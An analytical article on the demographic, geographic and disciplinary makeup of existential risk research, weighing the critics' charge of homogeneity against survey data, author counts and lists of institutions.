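# Who studies existential risk: demographic, geographic and disciplinary homogeneity in the field

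## The field, its founding institutions and the charge of homogeneity

Existential risk studies is a small field that studies events that could end human history or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Its subjects include asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. The field developed in the 2000s and 2010s around a few institutes in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its critics, several of whom work in it, argue that its researchers are too alike in demographics, location, academic background and values.

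An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent catastrophe, though definitions differ on which catastrophes count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in a 2002 paper, included any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, defines it more narrowly as the risk of extinction or of an irreversible collapse of society worldwide.

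A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious harm to a large share of humanity, whether or not recovery is possible. Most writers treat existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković suggested a threshold of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars in losses, the Global Challenges Foundation suggested 10% of the world's population, and Luke Kemp and colleagues suggested 25%. Covid-19 may meet the first threshold, with 7 million recorded deaths and estimates of up to 20 million. Even the 1918 influenza does not meet the 10% threshold, since it killed 5.4% of the people then alive by the highest estimate that Sundaram and Mani cite.

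Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Many effective altruists work on malaria or factory farming and have little to do with longtermism. But someone who wants to help as many people as possible and expects that most people have yet to be born has an obvious reason to worry about extinction.

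### How the field formed

Scientists had warned of man-made catastrophe since at least 1945, when veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but they mostly wrote about one danger at a time. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) dates the start of the field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which treated all such dangers as a single category.

Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed, in Oxford's philosophy department in 2005. The risk scholar Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, in 2011. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge dates from 2011 or 2012, depending on the account, and the Future of Life Institute from 2014. The Bay Area organisations leaned towards artificial intelligence from the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute,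 which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded as the Singularity Institute, works on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016.

Beard and Torres sort this history into three waves, each a set of concepts and methods rather than a group of people. Bostrom's early work, which defines the first wave, combined total utilitarianism with transhumanism. Total utilitarianism holds that more well-being in the universe is always better, so a larger happy population counts for more, and transhumanism holds that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. For someone who holds both views, the worst part of extinction is the loss of a vast posthuman future. Researchers in this wave typically took one hazard, traced the causal chain from trigger to disaster, and looked for a place to break it.

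The second wave came with the growth of EA after 2009. It dropped the commitment to transhumanism but kept the aim of maximising value, and it took its tools from decision theory. In expected value theory, researchers multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Bayesian probability lets them assign a probability to any outcome, even with little evidence. EA also brought money and recruits, and the field expanded quickly.

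In the third wave the field opened to disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers focus less on which single event could kill everyone and more on what makes societies fragile. Two papers from 2018 illustrate the change in personnel. One, by a philosopher of science, an ecologist, a scholar of disaster law, a computational geneticist, a conservation biologist and a cosmologist at the Cambridge centre, classifies catastrophes by which critical systems fail and how damage spreads. The other, by three legal scholars in Copenhagen, follows disaster research in considering vulnerability (how easily a hazard can hurt a society) and exposure (what puts people in its way) as well as the hazard itself.

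Beard and Torres place themselves in the third wave, so their account is partly a story of progress towards their own position, though they say that the older approaches persist and that EA longtermism remains one of the two dominant ones. Publication counts give the scheme some support. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, found about ten documents from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023. Conceptual and governance papers made up a large share of the work before 2010, while later work was spread more evenly across AI, climate change, pandemics and other topics, including food security from 2015. These counts classify papers by topic, so they don't show whether the researchers' disciplines also became more varied.

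### The charge

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the best-known case against the field's make-up in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Both worked in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Most of their paper attacks what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the claim that in some situations people ought to choose whatever they expect to be best for the far future.

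They also write that the main research centres cluster in a few of the world's most elite universities, with most of the field in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. They describe the field as unrepresentative of humanity and, to varying degrees, homogeneous in income, class, ideology, age, ethnicity, gender, nationality and religion, though they concede that this is true of many academic disciplines. They consider the homogeneity in professional background worse. The subject needs many disciplines, they argue, but the field is "at the highest levels dominated by analytic moral philosophers", who study ethics largely through close argument and thought experiments.

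Homogeneity matters more in this field than in, say, medieval history, partly because its researchers study the future of the whole species. Cremer and Kemp see avoiding extinction, or choosing a good long-term future, as a communal project, and argue that anyone who leaves some views out of it owes the rest of humanity a compelling reason. They answer the objection that scholars only write papers and decide nothing by arguing that the field seeks influence and gets it. A report by the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risks, Boris Johnson, as Britain's prime minister, cited the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, carries the field's advice into government.

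Their remaining argument concerns uncertainty. Researchers have no record of past human extinctions against which to test a forecast, so they have to rely on judgement to rank the risks, and that judgement depends on assumptions about how the world works and what is worth protecting. Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's definition, a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress counts as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have missed its potential. Many people would call it a success. If all the researchers share Bostrom's view, they are unlikely to notice that it is an assumption. Cremer and Kemp add that varied groups solve problems more accurately than uniform ones, relying on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page.

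The appeals to humanity at large and to policy influence are about legitimacy, so they would hold even if every conclusion the field had reached were correct. They also apply more strongly to policy advice than to research, as Cremer and Kemp accept. The argument from uncertainty is about accuracy, and it needs evidence that a field with different members would get different and better answers.

Cremer and Kemp document very little of what they say about composition. For the location of the field and the dominance of moral philosophers they offer neither a count nor a citation. When Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished *Democratising Risk* as a book chapter, both claims reappeared unchanged and still without a source. The figures they do give concern neighbouring matters:

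- In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male, and their median age was in the early thirties. The respondents were transhumanists, not risk researchers.
- In a survey of philosophers, 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. This suggests that the techno-utopian ethic is a minority taste among philosophers, but it has no bearing on how many philosophers the field employs.
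- By December 2021 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz founded, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI (some of it unrelated to existential risk), $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for global catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk.

The funding figures are the most solid of the three, and they support the claim that a few technology fortunes paid for much of the field. The identity of the funders may or may not explain anything about the researchers.

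Beard and Torres make a similar charge more confidently, but with no more data. They call it "beyond question" that the community is overwhelmingly white, male, able-bodied and English-speaking, and they place its elite universities in the United States, Britain and Scandinavia, a slightly different list from Cremer and Kemp's. Such testimony has some value because people who have worked in these institutes know who their colleagues are, but it cannot establish how large the imbalance is or whether it is any worse than in philosophy or computer science at the same universities.

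Others in the field have made the same complaint. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022) includes the field's diversity as one of its questions. Researchers who met at a 2023 workshop conceded in their *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* that the field was not yet plural enough.

### Three claims and four kinds of likeness

The charge that the field is too homogeneous combines three claims. The descriptive claim is that the researchers are alike, which a good headcount could settle. The causal claim is that their likeness distorts the work. To establish this, a critic has to show that other people would have asked other questions or reached other answers, and that the difference came from who the researchers were rather than from their funding or the methods they had learned. The remedial claim is that some particular change, such as a fellowship scheme, a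 regional institute or a citizens' assembly, would improve matters. Evidence for that has to come from trying the change, or from fields that have tried it.

None of these claims follows from the one before. A homogeneous group might still do sound work if outsiders check that work closely enough. Even if homogeneity does distort the work, the cause might be a shared commitment to total utilitarianism. In that case, an institute that hired more women with the same commitment would improve its gender ratio but might not change how it ranks risks.

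Homogeneity can be demographic (gender, race, age, class and nationality), geographic (where people work), disciplinary (what they trained in) or moral (what they think matters morally). The four probably go together to some extent, but a group can be uniform in one respect and varied in another. The Cambridge classification had six authors from six specialisms, all working at one centre in a small English city. An institute could also recruit on every continent and hire only moral philosophers. Cremer and Kemp's central complaint is about values, and they ask for cognitive diversity, meaning variety in how people represent problems, search for solutions and interpret evidence. They list demographic traits in a single sentence, and they do not argue the empirical question of whether demographic variety would produce cognitive diversity.

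### Who counts as the field

Even the descriptive claim needs a population to count, and there is no agreed one. Critics and defenders have at least three in mind.

One definition of the field covers authors who use its terms. Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of publications, for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and got 3,437 documents. They then removed papers that shared almost no references with the rest, and clusters that used the words in another sense, such as the threat an illness poses to a patient. That left 1,105. Sundaram and Mani searched Scopus, a commercial catalogue, for the same phrases and got 455 and 131 results, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the OpenAlex search included full texts where available, but the size of the literature still varies several-fold with the choice of catalogue and filter.

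Any search of this kind also includes some people who don't belong to the field and misses some who do. It may include a climate scientist who mentions existential risk once, in a closing paragraph, while missing a nuclear strategist who has spent thirty years studying how a war might start but never uses either phrase. Jehn and colleagues note that nuclear war did not form its own cluster, despite its long history as a research subject. Much of the field's writing also circulates on the Effective Altruism Forum or in shared Google documents, as Sundaram and Mani note from experience, and catalogues of academic publications do not cover it.

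Staff of the field's institutes make up another population, but it is hard to decide which institutes belong. Sundaram and Mani list only four university centres devoted mainly to these risks: the ones in Oxford and Cambridge, a graduate school in Kyoto and a centre at Peking University. Yet in the body of the same review they write that no institution in Asia or Africa explicitly focuses on them. Presumably the two Asian centres meet one criterion and fail a stricter one, but the review leaves it unclear whether the field is established in Asia. Their wider list includes the World Economic Forum and Chatham House, most of whose staff probably don't think of themselves as working in existential risk studies.

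Beard and Torres guess that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", are effective altruists with longtermist convictions, but they have no survey to support this. Even if they are right, most effective altruists do no research on catastrophe. A survey of the movement may describe the pool from which the institutes recruit, but it will also include people outside the field, such as a software engineer who gives a tenth of her salary to buy bed nets.

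Cremer and Kemp's remark about "the highest levels" points to an even smaller group, the directors, the most-cited authors and perhaps the funders, who could all be philosophers even if the junior staff were not. Counting everyone who has used the terms will probably make the field look more varied than its core is, because the count includes many people whose main work lies elsewhere.

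## Gender, race and age: what surveys and author counts show

Nobody has taken a census of existential risk researchers. The closest substitutes are a count of authors by Jehn and colleagues and the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two among members of the effective altruism movement. About three-quarters of the authors and just over two-thirds of the survey respondents are men. Three-quarters of the respondents are White. Smaller counts cover the staff of longtermist organisations and people who work on AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

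### Authors

Jehn and colleagues sorted the documents from their OpenAlex search by subject using bibliographic coupling, which links documents that cite the same works. The method assumes that papers with similar reference lists deal with similar subjects. A shared reference counted for less if many other documents also cited it, so two papers didn't look alike merely because both cited Bostrom. Software then grouped the linked documents into clusters, and the researchers kept ten, which they named after topics such as pandemics, governance and climate change. They estimated authors' gender with gender-guesser, a program that guesses it from a first name.

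Around 75% of the authors were classified as male. The share was around 85% in the cluster on food security and global resilience, and the clusters on AI, risk management and the field's foundations were also heavily male. Only pandemics and biotechnology had close to equal numbers of men and women. None of the ten most prolific authors was a woman.

The all-male top ten is weaker evidence of a general barrier to women than it looks. If a quarter of authors are women, and women publish as much as men, the chance that ten authors drawn at random would all be men is about 6% (0.75<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.056). But many of the most prolific authors work on food security, where a small group writes most of the papers. If all ten came from a pool that was 85% male, the chance would be about 20%. The list may therefore reflect a few productive men in one small area more than any general barrier. Jehn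 and colleagues also used citations and OpenAlex's relevance score to identify the most influential researchers, and again named only men (Bostrom, Ord and Ćirković).

Guessing gender from first names causes some errors. The program can't classify initials, has no category for non-binary people, and is bound to struggle with names that lose information in transliteration, as many Chinese names do. Jehn and colleagues reply that mistakes about individuals don't matter when they report only totals. That holds only if the mistakes cancel out, which they won't if the program misses women more often than men. Still, authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60% of the publications, and most of their names are probably easy to classify, so these errors are unlikely to change the 75% figure much.

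The choice of population probably matters more. Most papers in the pandemics cluster use "existential risk" loosely, to convey how dangerous pandemics are, and their authors may never have heard of Bostrom's definition. Because this cluster is one of the two near gender parity, including it lowers the male share for the whole literature. Among people who consider themselves existential risk researchers, the share of men is probably above 75%.

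### Effective altruists

People find the EA Survey through newsletters and social media and choose whether to take part. The 2024 round had 2,078 respondents. Of those who gave their gender, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, and the rest were non-binary or described themselves in another way. By race, 75% were White, 10.3% were Asian and 4.9% chose two or more identities. The median age was 31. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarised new findings from this round as late as February 2026, so the round's demographic figures are probably the latest available.

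| Year | Men (%) | Women (%) | White (%) | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75.9 | 22.5 | – | 25 |
| 2017 | 71.8 | 26.1 | 88.5 | 27 |
| 2018 | 67.9 | 29.8 | 83.4 | 28 |
| 2020 | 70.5 | 26.5 | 81.5 | 27 |
| 2022 | 66.2 | 29.3 | 78.0 | 29 |
| 2024 | 68.8 | 26.3 | 75.0 | 31 |

The male share fell by seven points in ten years, but all of that drop came before 2018. Women made up almost exactly the same share in 2024 as in 2017. The rise in the male share between 2022 and 2024 may be noise, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (64.6–67.9% and 66.7–70.9%). Fewer people also answered the gender question in 2024 (1,916, down from 3,245 in 2022), so the change could reflect who stopped filling in the survey.

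Race appears to have changed more. The share of respondents who are not White rose from 11.5% in 2017 to 25% in 2024, though some of this rise may depend on how analysts counted people who selected more than one race. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 83% of respondents selected White and 75.9% selected only White. The later table gives 81.5% for the same year, which matches neither figure. If the 75% for 2024 excludes people of mixed race, as the separate category for them suggests, the comparable figure for 2020 may be 75.9%, and the White share has hardly changed since then. The fall from 88.5% in 2017 is too large to dismiss as an effect of counting methods, but its exact size is uncertain.

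Age receives less attention than gender or race, but by one measure effective altruists are more alike in age than in either. About 80% of the 2020 survey respondents were under 35, and Rethink Priorities pointed out that the sample contained fewer people over 34 than women or non-white people. The median age has since risen by four years. A movement this young contains few people who have run a ministry, a hospital or a power grid, because most of those people are well over 34.

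Respondents also come disproportionately from elite universities. Of the 1,652 people who named a university in 2024, about 30% had attended one ranked in the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one in the top 200. Oxford was the most common (4.7%), followed by Cambridge (3.5%) and Harvard (2.4%). The best evidence on class is a question in the 2020 round about whether respondents were in the first generation of their family to go to university. Among those living in the United States, 11.5% were, compared with 33% of American students in 2011–12. The comparison is rough because first-generation students have become less common over time and are rarer at elite universities, making up around 15% of students at Harvard.

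Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement, because there is no membership list to compare them with. The analysts suspect that less committed members are less likely to reply. This bias may help a little for studying the risk field, since committed members are more likely to work in it. The racial categories are a bigger problem because they follow American usage. A Turkish or Brazilian respondent may find no category that clearly fits, and "Asian" combines people from Lahore and Osaka. The White share of an international sample also doesn't show whether the movement is whiter than the countries it recruits from.

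Among effective altruists surveyed in 2024, 20.2% of men and 14% of women gave research, of any kind, as their main strategy for having an impact through their careers. If those rates hold for everyone who stated a gender, men outnumber women by nearly four to one among those who chose research, compared with 2.6 to one in the whole sample. The movement's overall gender ratio probably understates how male its researchers are.

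A 2020 survey by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy came closer to the field itself, covering people who were doing longtermist work or were interested in it. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, reports that it had about a tenth as many respondents as that year's EA Survey. Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite, so the results describe people its staff knew of and thought promising. One of the best-supported claims about these people is that they went to the same few universities. In the survey, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one. Counting only undergraduate degrees, 44% had been to a top-15 university, compared with roughly 15% in the 2019 EA Survey.

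### What the "white" charge rests on

Jehn and colleagues did not try to infer race from names, so their count cannot support the claim that the field is white. Critics usually state that claim as common knowledge. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) summarizes AI ethicists' case against alignment researchers, who try to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The ethicists describe the alignment group as mostly "highly-educated white men" from affluent and secular backgrounds, and therefore doubt its claim to speak impartially for humanity. The description may well be accurate, but the paper is reporting the ethicists' argument and provides no headcount to support it.

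Other critics look at what researchers write about. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined six years of published AI papers, including 2,182 on AI safety, and found that none of the safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities. This finding cannot show who wrote the papers, some of which could have Black authors. Some topics, such as how to read the internal workings of a neural network, also give researchers little reason to name any community.

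The closest thing to a racial headcount of the field dates from February 2020. An analyst went through the team pages of 21 longtermist organisations, which listed 459 people, and judged from photographs and occasional web searches that about 14% were people of colour. Ten of the organisations had an entirely white core staff. People of colour held 25% of support roles, such as operations and administration, but only 4% of leadership roles. They made up 20% of core staff at university-based organisations and 3% at the others, most of which were independent charities.

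Much of the racial diversity in the sample came from one programme, Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship, where nine of the 15 fellows were people of colour. The fellows made up only 6% of the core staff in the sample but 26% of its people of colour. Without the fellowship, the share of people of colour across all roles drops to about 10%.

Photographs are poor evidence of race, and the most likely error is to count people of mixed race as white. A critic of the count raised this at the time, and the analyst accepted that it might explain most of the gap between longtermist staff and the EA Survey. About 6.5% of EA respondents then described themselves as mixed, while the analyst had counted only about 1% of the staff as possibly mixed. Correcting for this would raise the non-white share of staff to near 20%, about the same as in the movement. It would do little to explain why leaders were so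 much whiter than support staff, unless leaders were also more often of mixed race. The claim that longtermist organisations were mostly white in 2020 is well supported, but any estimate of how white they are now is largely guesswork, because the sample is nearly seven years old and at least one of the institutes that made up the field then has since closed.

### AI safety researchers

AI safety is the largest branch of the field, and separate surveys suggest that it was more male than the rest, at least until recently. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, recruiting them through posts on two online forums and promising a $40 donation to charity for each eligible reply. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and most respondents were under 30. In a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists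 who did not work on alignment, the ratio was about two to one.

A ratio of nine to one in a sample of 125 means about a dozen women, so a few more replies from women would have changed it noticeably. One reader suspected that people with time to fill in surveys were mostly junior and on the fringes of the work. The organisers answered that about 80% of the sample had funding for their research and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Those figures are better evidence against the worry about fringe respondents than against self-selection.

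Records from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, don't depend on who answers a forum post. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) describes a cohort of 63 scholars and 20 mentors. Men outnumbered women by four to one among the scholars and by twelve to one among the mentors, so one or two of the mentors were women. The field may be becoming less male as new people enter it, or women may be less likely to stay and become mentors, but a single cohort can't show which.

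Women made up about 18% of applicants that winter, and their share has grown since. In MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, an analysis from May 2026, it rises in every cohort, from 24% in the seventh to 31% in the tenth, which ran in summer 2026. Among applicants whom mentors judged good enough to admit, women's share did not rise steadily. It was 30% in the seventh cohort, then 21%, 31% and 28%. These groups are small (between 47 and 107 people), so the figures are compatible with no change or a modest rise. Many applicants also have no recorded gender. According to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 2,210 people completed applications for the tenth cohort, and the gender analysis covers only 1,373 of them. MATS also collects data on race, but most of the groups are too small to draw many conclusions from.

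### Is the field unusual?

Estimates of women's share of AI researchers vary with who is counted, but all are low. *Voices of Her* (2023) puts it at 18% of AI scholars with more than 100 citations, and *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) cites around 22% for the field. In the United States, women made up 26% of people hired into AI roles in 2025, compared with 50% for other roles, according to LinkedIn data in WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026). They made up 18% of new hires with the title "member of technical staff", which leading AI companies commonly use for their researchers and engineers.

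About a quarter of authors in the existential risk literature are women, so it is no more male than AI, though it is more male than science as a whole. *On International Day of Women and Girls in Science*, an article on the trade site GoGeomatics, puts women at roughly 33% of researchers worldwide and their share in engineering and technology at between 20% and 28%. Women made up about 10% of the alignment researchers in the forum survey, well below any of these figures, while their share of recent MATS applicants was above most of the estimates for AI.

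AI ethics, the source of much of the criticism, also has a male majority. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) sorted researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, by the keywords attached to their work. Men made up 66% of those working on ethics and 70% of those working on fairness.

Jehn and colleagues attribute the gender imbalance in their data partly to the shortage of women in the technical fields from which existential risk studies grew, and partly to biased professional networks, stereotypes about expertise and a lack of women in senior posts. They did not test these explanations. The first partly fits their clusters, since AI is heavily male while pandemics and biotechnology, which draw on the life sciences, are close to parity. It fits food security badly, because nothing about the subject obviously explains why 85% of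 the authors are men. This cluster grew directly out of the field's founding texts, and a small group dominates it, so its gender ratio probably has more to do with who started the work and whom they recruited.

Whether longtermist organisations look unusually white depends on the comparison group. In the 2020 staff count, 13–14% of longtermist staff were people of colour, compared with 15% of academics at British universities, 17% of members of the American Philosophical Association and 18% of Oxford undergraduates. Allowing for errors in classifying staff from photographs, longtermist organisations were about as white as academic philosophy or a British university. They were far whiter than computer science departments at top American universities, where people of colour often make up a majority of the students. Computer science is the more natural comparison for the roughly one quarter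 of the organisations that worked on AI in the Bay Area.

The main racial difference between effective altruists and AI researchers is that a smaller share of effective altruists are Asian. In a survey for *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), 60% of AI researchers identified as White, 26% as Asian, 4% as Hispanic and 1% as Black. The White share was 15 points lower than in the 2024 EA Survey, and the Asian share was about 16 points higher. The comparison is approximate because the surveys were five years apart and recorded mixed race differently. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes AI research as dominated by White and Asian men who speak English. An existential risk institute whose staff matched the racial makeup of AI researchers would have more Asian staff than one that matched the EA Survey, but still almost no Black staff.

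If the field inherited its imbalance from philosophy and computer science, its own hiring is less to blame. Cremer and Kemp's argument about legitimacy still applies, because it does not depend on how the group became so uniform.

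## Where the research is done

Authors in the United States and Britain write around 60% of the literature on existential and global catastrophic risk, and most of the other authors also work in rich countries. Institutes in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area shaped the field, but the claim that most of it is based there is harder to support. The wider effective altruism movement is spread over hundreds of cities, and two prominent Oxford institutes have closed since 2024.

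### Publications by country

The 60% figure comes from the OpenAlex search by Jehn and colleagues, who also found substantial contributions from Germany, Australia and Canada. The vast majority of authors worked in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy but include Mexico, Colombia and Turkey.

Sundaram and Mani got a similar result from Scopus. They attribute 64.8% of publications up to 2024 to the United States and Britain, 38.8% to other European countries, 3.6% to Southern and Southeast Asia, 3.4% to South America and 1.1% to Africa. These figures add up to 111.7%, even without Canada, Australia, China or Japan, because Scopus credits a paper to every country where one of its authors works. If Sundaram and Mani reached 64.8% by adding the American and British totals, they counted papers with authors in both countries twice, and the true share of papers with an author in either country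 is lower.

This way of counting overstates the contribution of regions whose researchers mostly appear as co-authors. A paper with five authors in Cambridge and one in Accra adds as much to Africa's total as to Britain's. Even so, Africa's 1.1% is only about six of the 586 documents that the two Scopus searches returned, including any that appeared in both.

Both teams searched for English phrases, and Sundaram and Mani call their own analysis crude. A Brazilian paper on the collapse of civilisation would turn up only if its author had also described it in English using one of the field's two terms. Sundaram and Mani's list of institutions includes two French groups concerned with the collapse of industrial society, the Institut Momentum and the Observatoire des vécus du collapse, but a search for "existential risk" will probably miss much of what such groups write. The Emerging Technology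 Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, acknowledges the same problem with its counts of AI papers. The five most productive organisations in ETO's *The state of global AI research* are all Chinese, and their lead would probably grow if the count included papers in Chinese.

Language may therefore explain part of the low figures for China and Latin America. It explains much less about India, Nigeria or Kenya, where academics publish mainly in English. If the searches miss researchers there who study famine, epidemics or war, it is more likely because those researchers don't use the field's terms.

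### Asia, Africa and Latin America

Sundaram and Mani write that no institution in Asia or Africa explicitly focuses on these risks, yet they list Kyoto's Graduate School of Advanced Integrated Studies in Human Survivability and Peking's Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity. The names may explain this, since neither contains the field's terms, although the Peking centre's name is close to that of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The Kyoto centre is also a graduate school, which presumably spends much of its time on teaching.

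The statement is more accurate for Africa. The only clearly African entry is the African Centre for Disaster Studies, and Sundaram and Mani point out that most disasters are far smaller than the catastrophes the field studies. They name one organisation for Latin America, the think tank Riesgos Catastróficos Globales.

Concern about AI has since produced new bodies in Asia. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, presents itself as the counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It is a coalition of existing Chinese institutions and has no staff of its own and almost no budget, according to a contractor's spring 2026 survey of AI safety organisations (*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, 2026). The association gives Chinese experts a way to advise their government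 and talk to foreign ones, but it probably adds few research posts.

Singapore has funded research through its Digital Trust Centre, founded in June 2022 with $37 million, according to CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*. The centre tests AI systems, works on safer ways to design and deploy them, and develops methods for tracing AI-generated content. Only some of this work relates to global catastrophe.

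Papers on AI safety come from a wider range of countries than papers on existential risk. ETO's *AI safety* covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and credits each one to every country where an author's organisation is based. The last column of the table covers roughly the most-cited tenth of the articles.

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles (%) | Share of highly cited articles (%) |
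|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21 | 30 |
| China | 6,772 | 12 | 16 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4 | 6 |
| India | 2,327 | 4 | 2 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3 | 4 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2 | 4 |

The shares are low partly because some articles lack information about where their authors work. The shares imply a total of about 56,000 articles, about fifty times as many as Jehn and colleagues kept, so most must have little to do with extinction. Many probably deal with narrower faults, such as an image classifier that fails in bad weather.

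Even with that reservation, the table shows that many people outside the West have relevant technical skills. India's annual output grew almost sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024 and China's more than fourfold, while American output rose by two-thirds. Indian articles average 13 citations, compared with 48 for American ones, though many of the Indian articles are too recent to have been cited much. Singapore contributes 3% of the highly cited articles, about half as many as Britain. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, authors at Chinese organisations account for a smaller share of AI safety research than of AI research as a whole.

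Governments outside the West also have some say in how experts summarise this research. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Mexico, nominated members of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The panel gave technical feedback to the chair, the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A country can have a seat on the panel even if its nominee has no colleagues at home who work on the subject.

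### Oxford, Cambridge and the Bay Area

Cremer and Kemp claim that most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge and the Bay Area. Sundaram and Mani's list of institutions allows a rough test of this. Of its 18 university institutes, four were in these hubs: one in Oxford, one in Cambridge, and two in the Bay Area, at Stanford and Berkeley. Eleven of the 18 are in the United States, including ones at Harvard and in Hawaii. Stockholm has three entries, counting think tanks. The list suggests that the field is heavily American, but that most of its institutions are outside the hubs.

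However, many of the institutes on this list treat existential risk as one subject among several. Those that specialise in it are fewer and closer together. Jehn and colleagues found that many of the most prolific authors work, or used to work, at four organisations: the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. Of the three researchers they consider most influential, Bostrom and Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Ćirković is an astronomer in Belgrade.

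No Bay Area organisation is among the four, but a count of academic papers will understate the area's importance to the field. OpenAlex mainly records university affiliations, and several Bay Area organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are independent charities.

The wider effective altruism movement is less concentrated in the United States and Britain than the research literature is. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that 34.4% of respondents live in the United States, 13.5% in Britain, 32% in the rest of Europe and 20% elsewhere. But only about 7% live in low- and middle-income countries, and about half of those are in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

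London had the most respondents (6.7%), followed by the Bay Area (5.7%), Washington (3.8%) and New York (3.3%). Most respondents lived outside the major hubs. London is not on Cremer and Kemp's list of three places, although it is about an hour by train from both Oxford and Cambridge.

The most committed members are more concentrated. In Oxford, 72% of respondents placed themselves in the highest engagement category, compared with 51% in Washington, 49% in London and 24% across the United States. An earlier round of the survey listed working at an effective altruist organisation as an example of that category, so Oxford's figure was partly a result of the jobs available there. The figure may have fallen since, because one of the main employers of highly engaged people in the city closed in 2025.

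The 2019 results test the three-hub claim more directly. About 12% of respondents who named a city that year lived in the Bay Area, Oxford or Cambridge. Among the most engaged respondents, the share was about 23%, well short of a majority. Researchers may be more concentrated than highly engaged members in general, some of whom run a local group or work on global health, but no survey has measured this.

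People who work at the same institute may have grown up in different countries. Of the respondents living in Britain in 2024, 34.1% originally came from another country, compared with 12.4% of those in the United States. In Switzerland, 62% did, though most of them came from Germany and France.

The field's meetings are harder to map than its members. Jehn and colleagues recommend starting new conferences, and they found no journal that covers the field's full breadth. Researchers currently rely heavily on events that individual institutes organise, which gives places with institutes an advantage out of proportion to their population.

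Cremer and Kemp's claim is therefore wrong about the movement and about institutions with a broad interest in catastrophe. It is closer to the truth about the few specialised institutes that existed when they wrote in 2021, but that group has since changed.

### Closures in Oxford and growth in London

In 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*. Sundaram and Mani's May 2025 list still includes the institute, though their main text describes it as closed.

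The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. It used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how to do the most good, and its staff wrote some of the main academic papers for and against longtermism. It also hosted 20 academic workshops and trained young economists. It lists 14 university placements for these economists, with nine in the United States, three in Britain, one in France and one in Switzerland.

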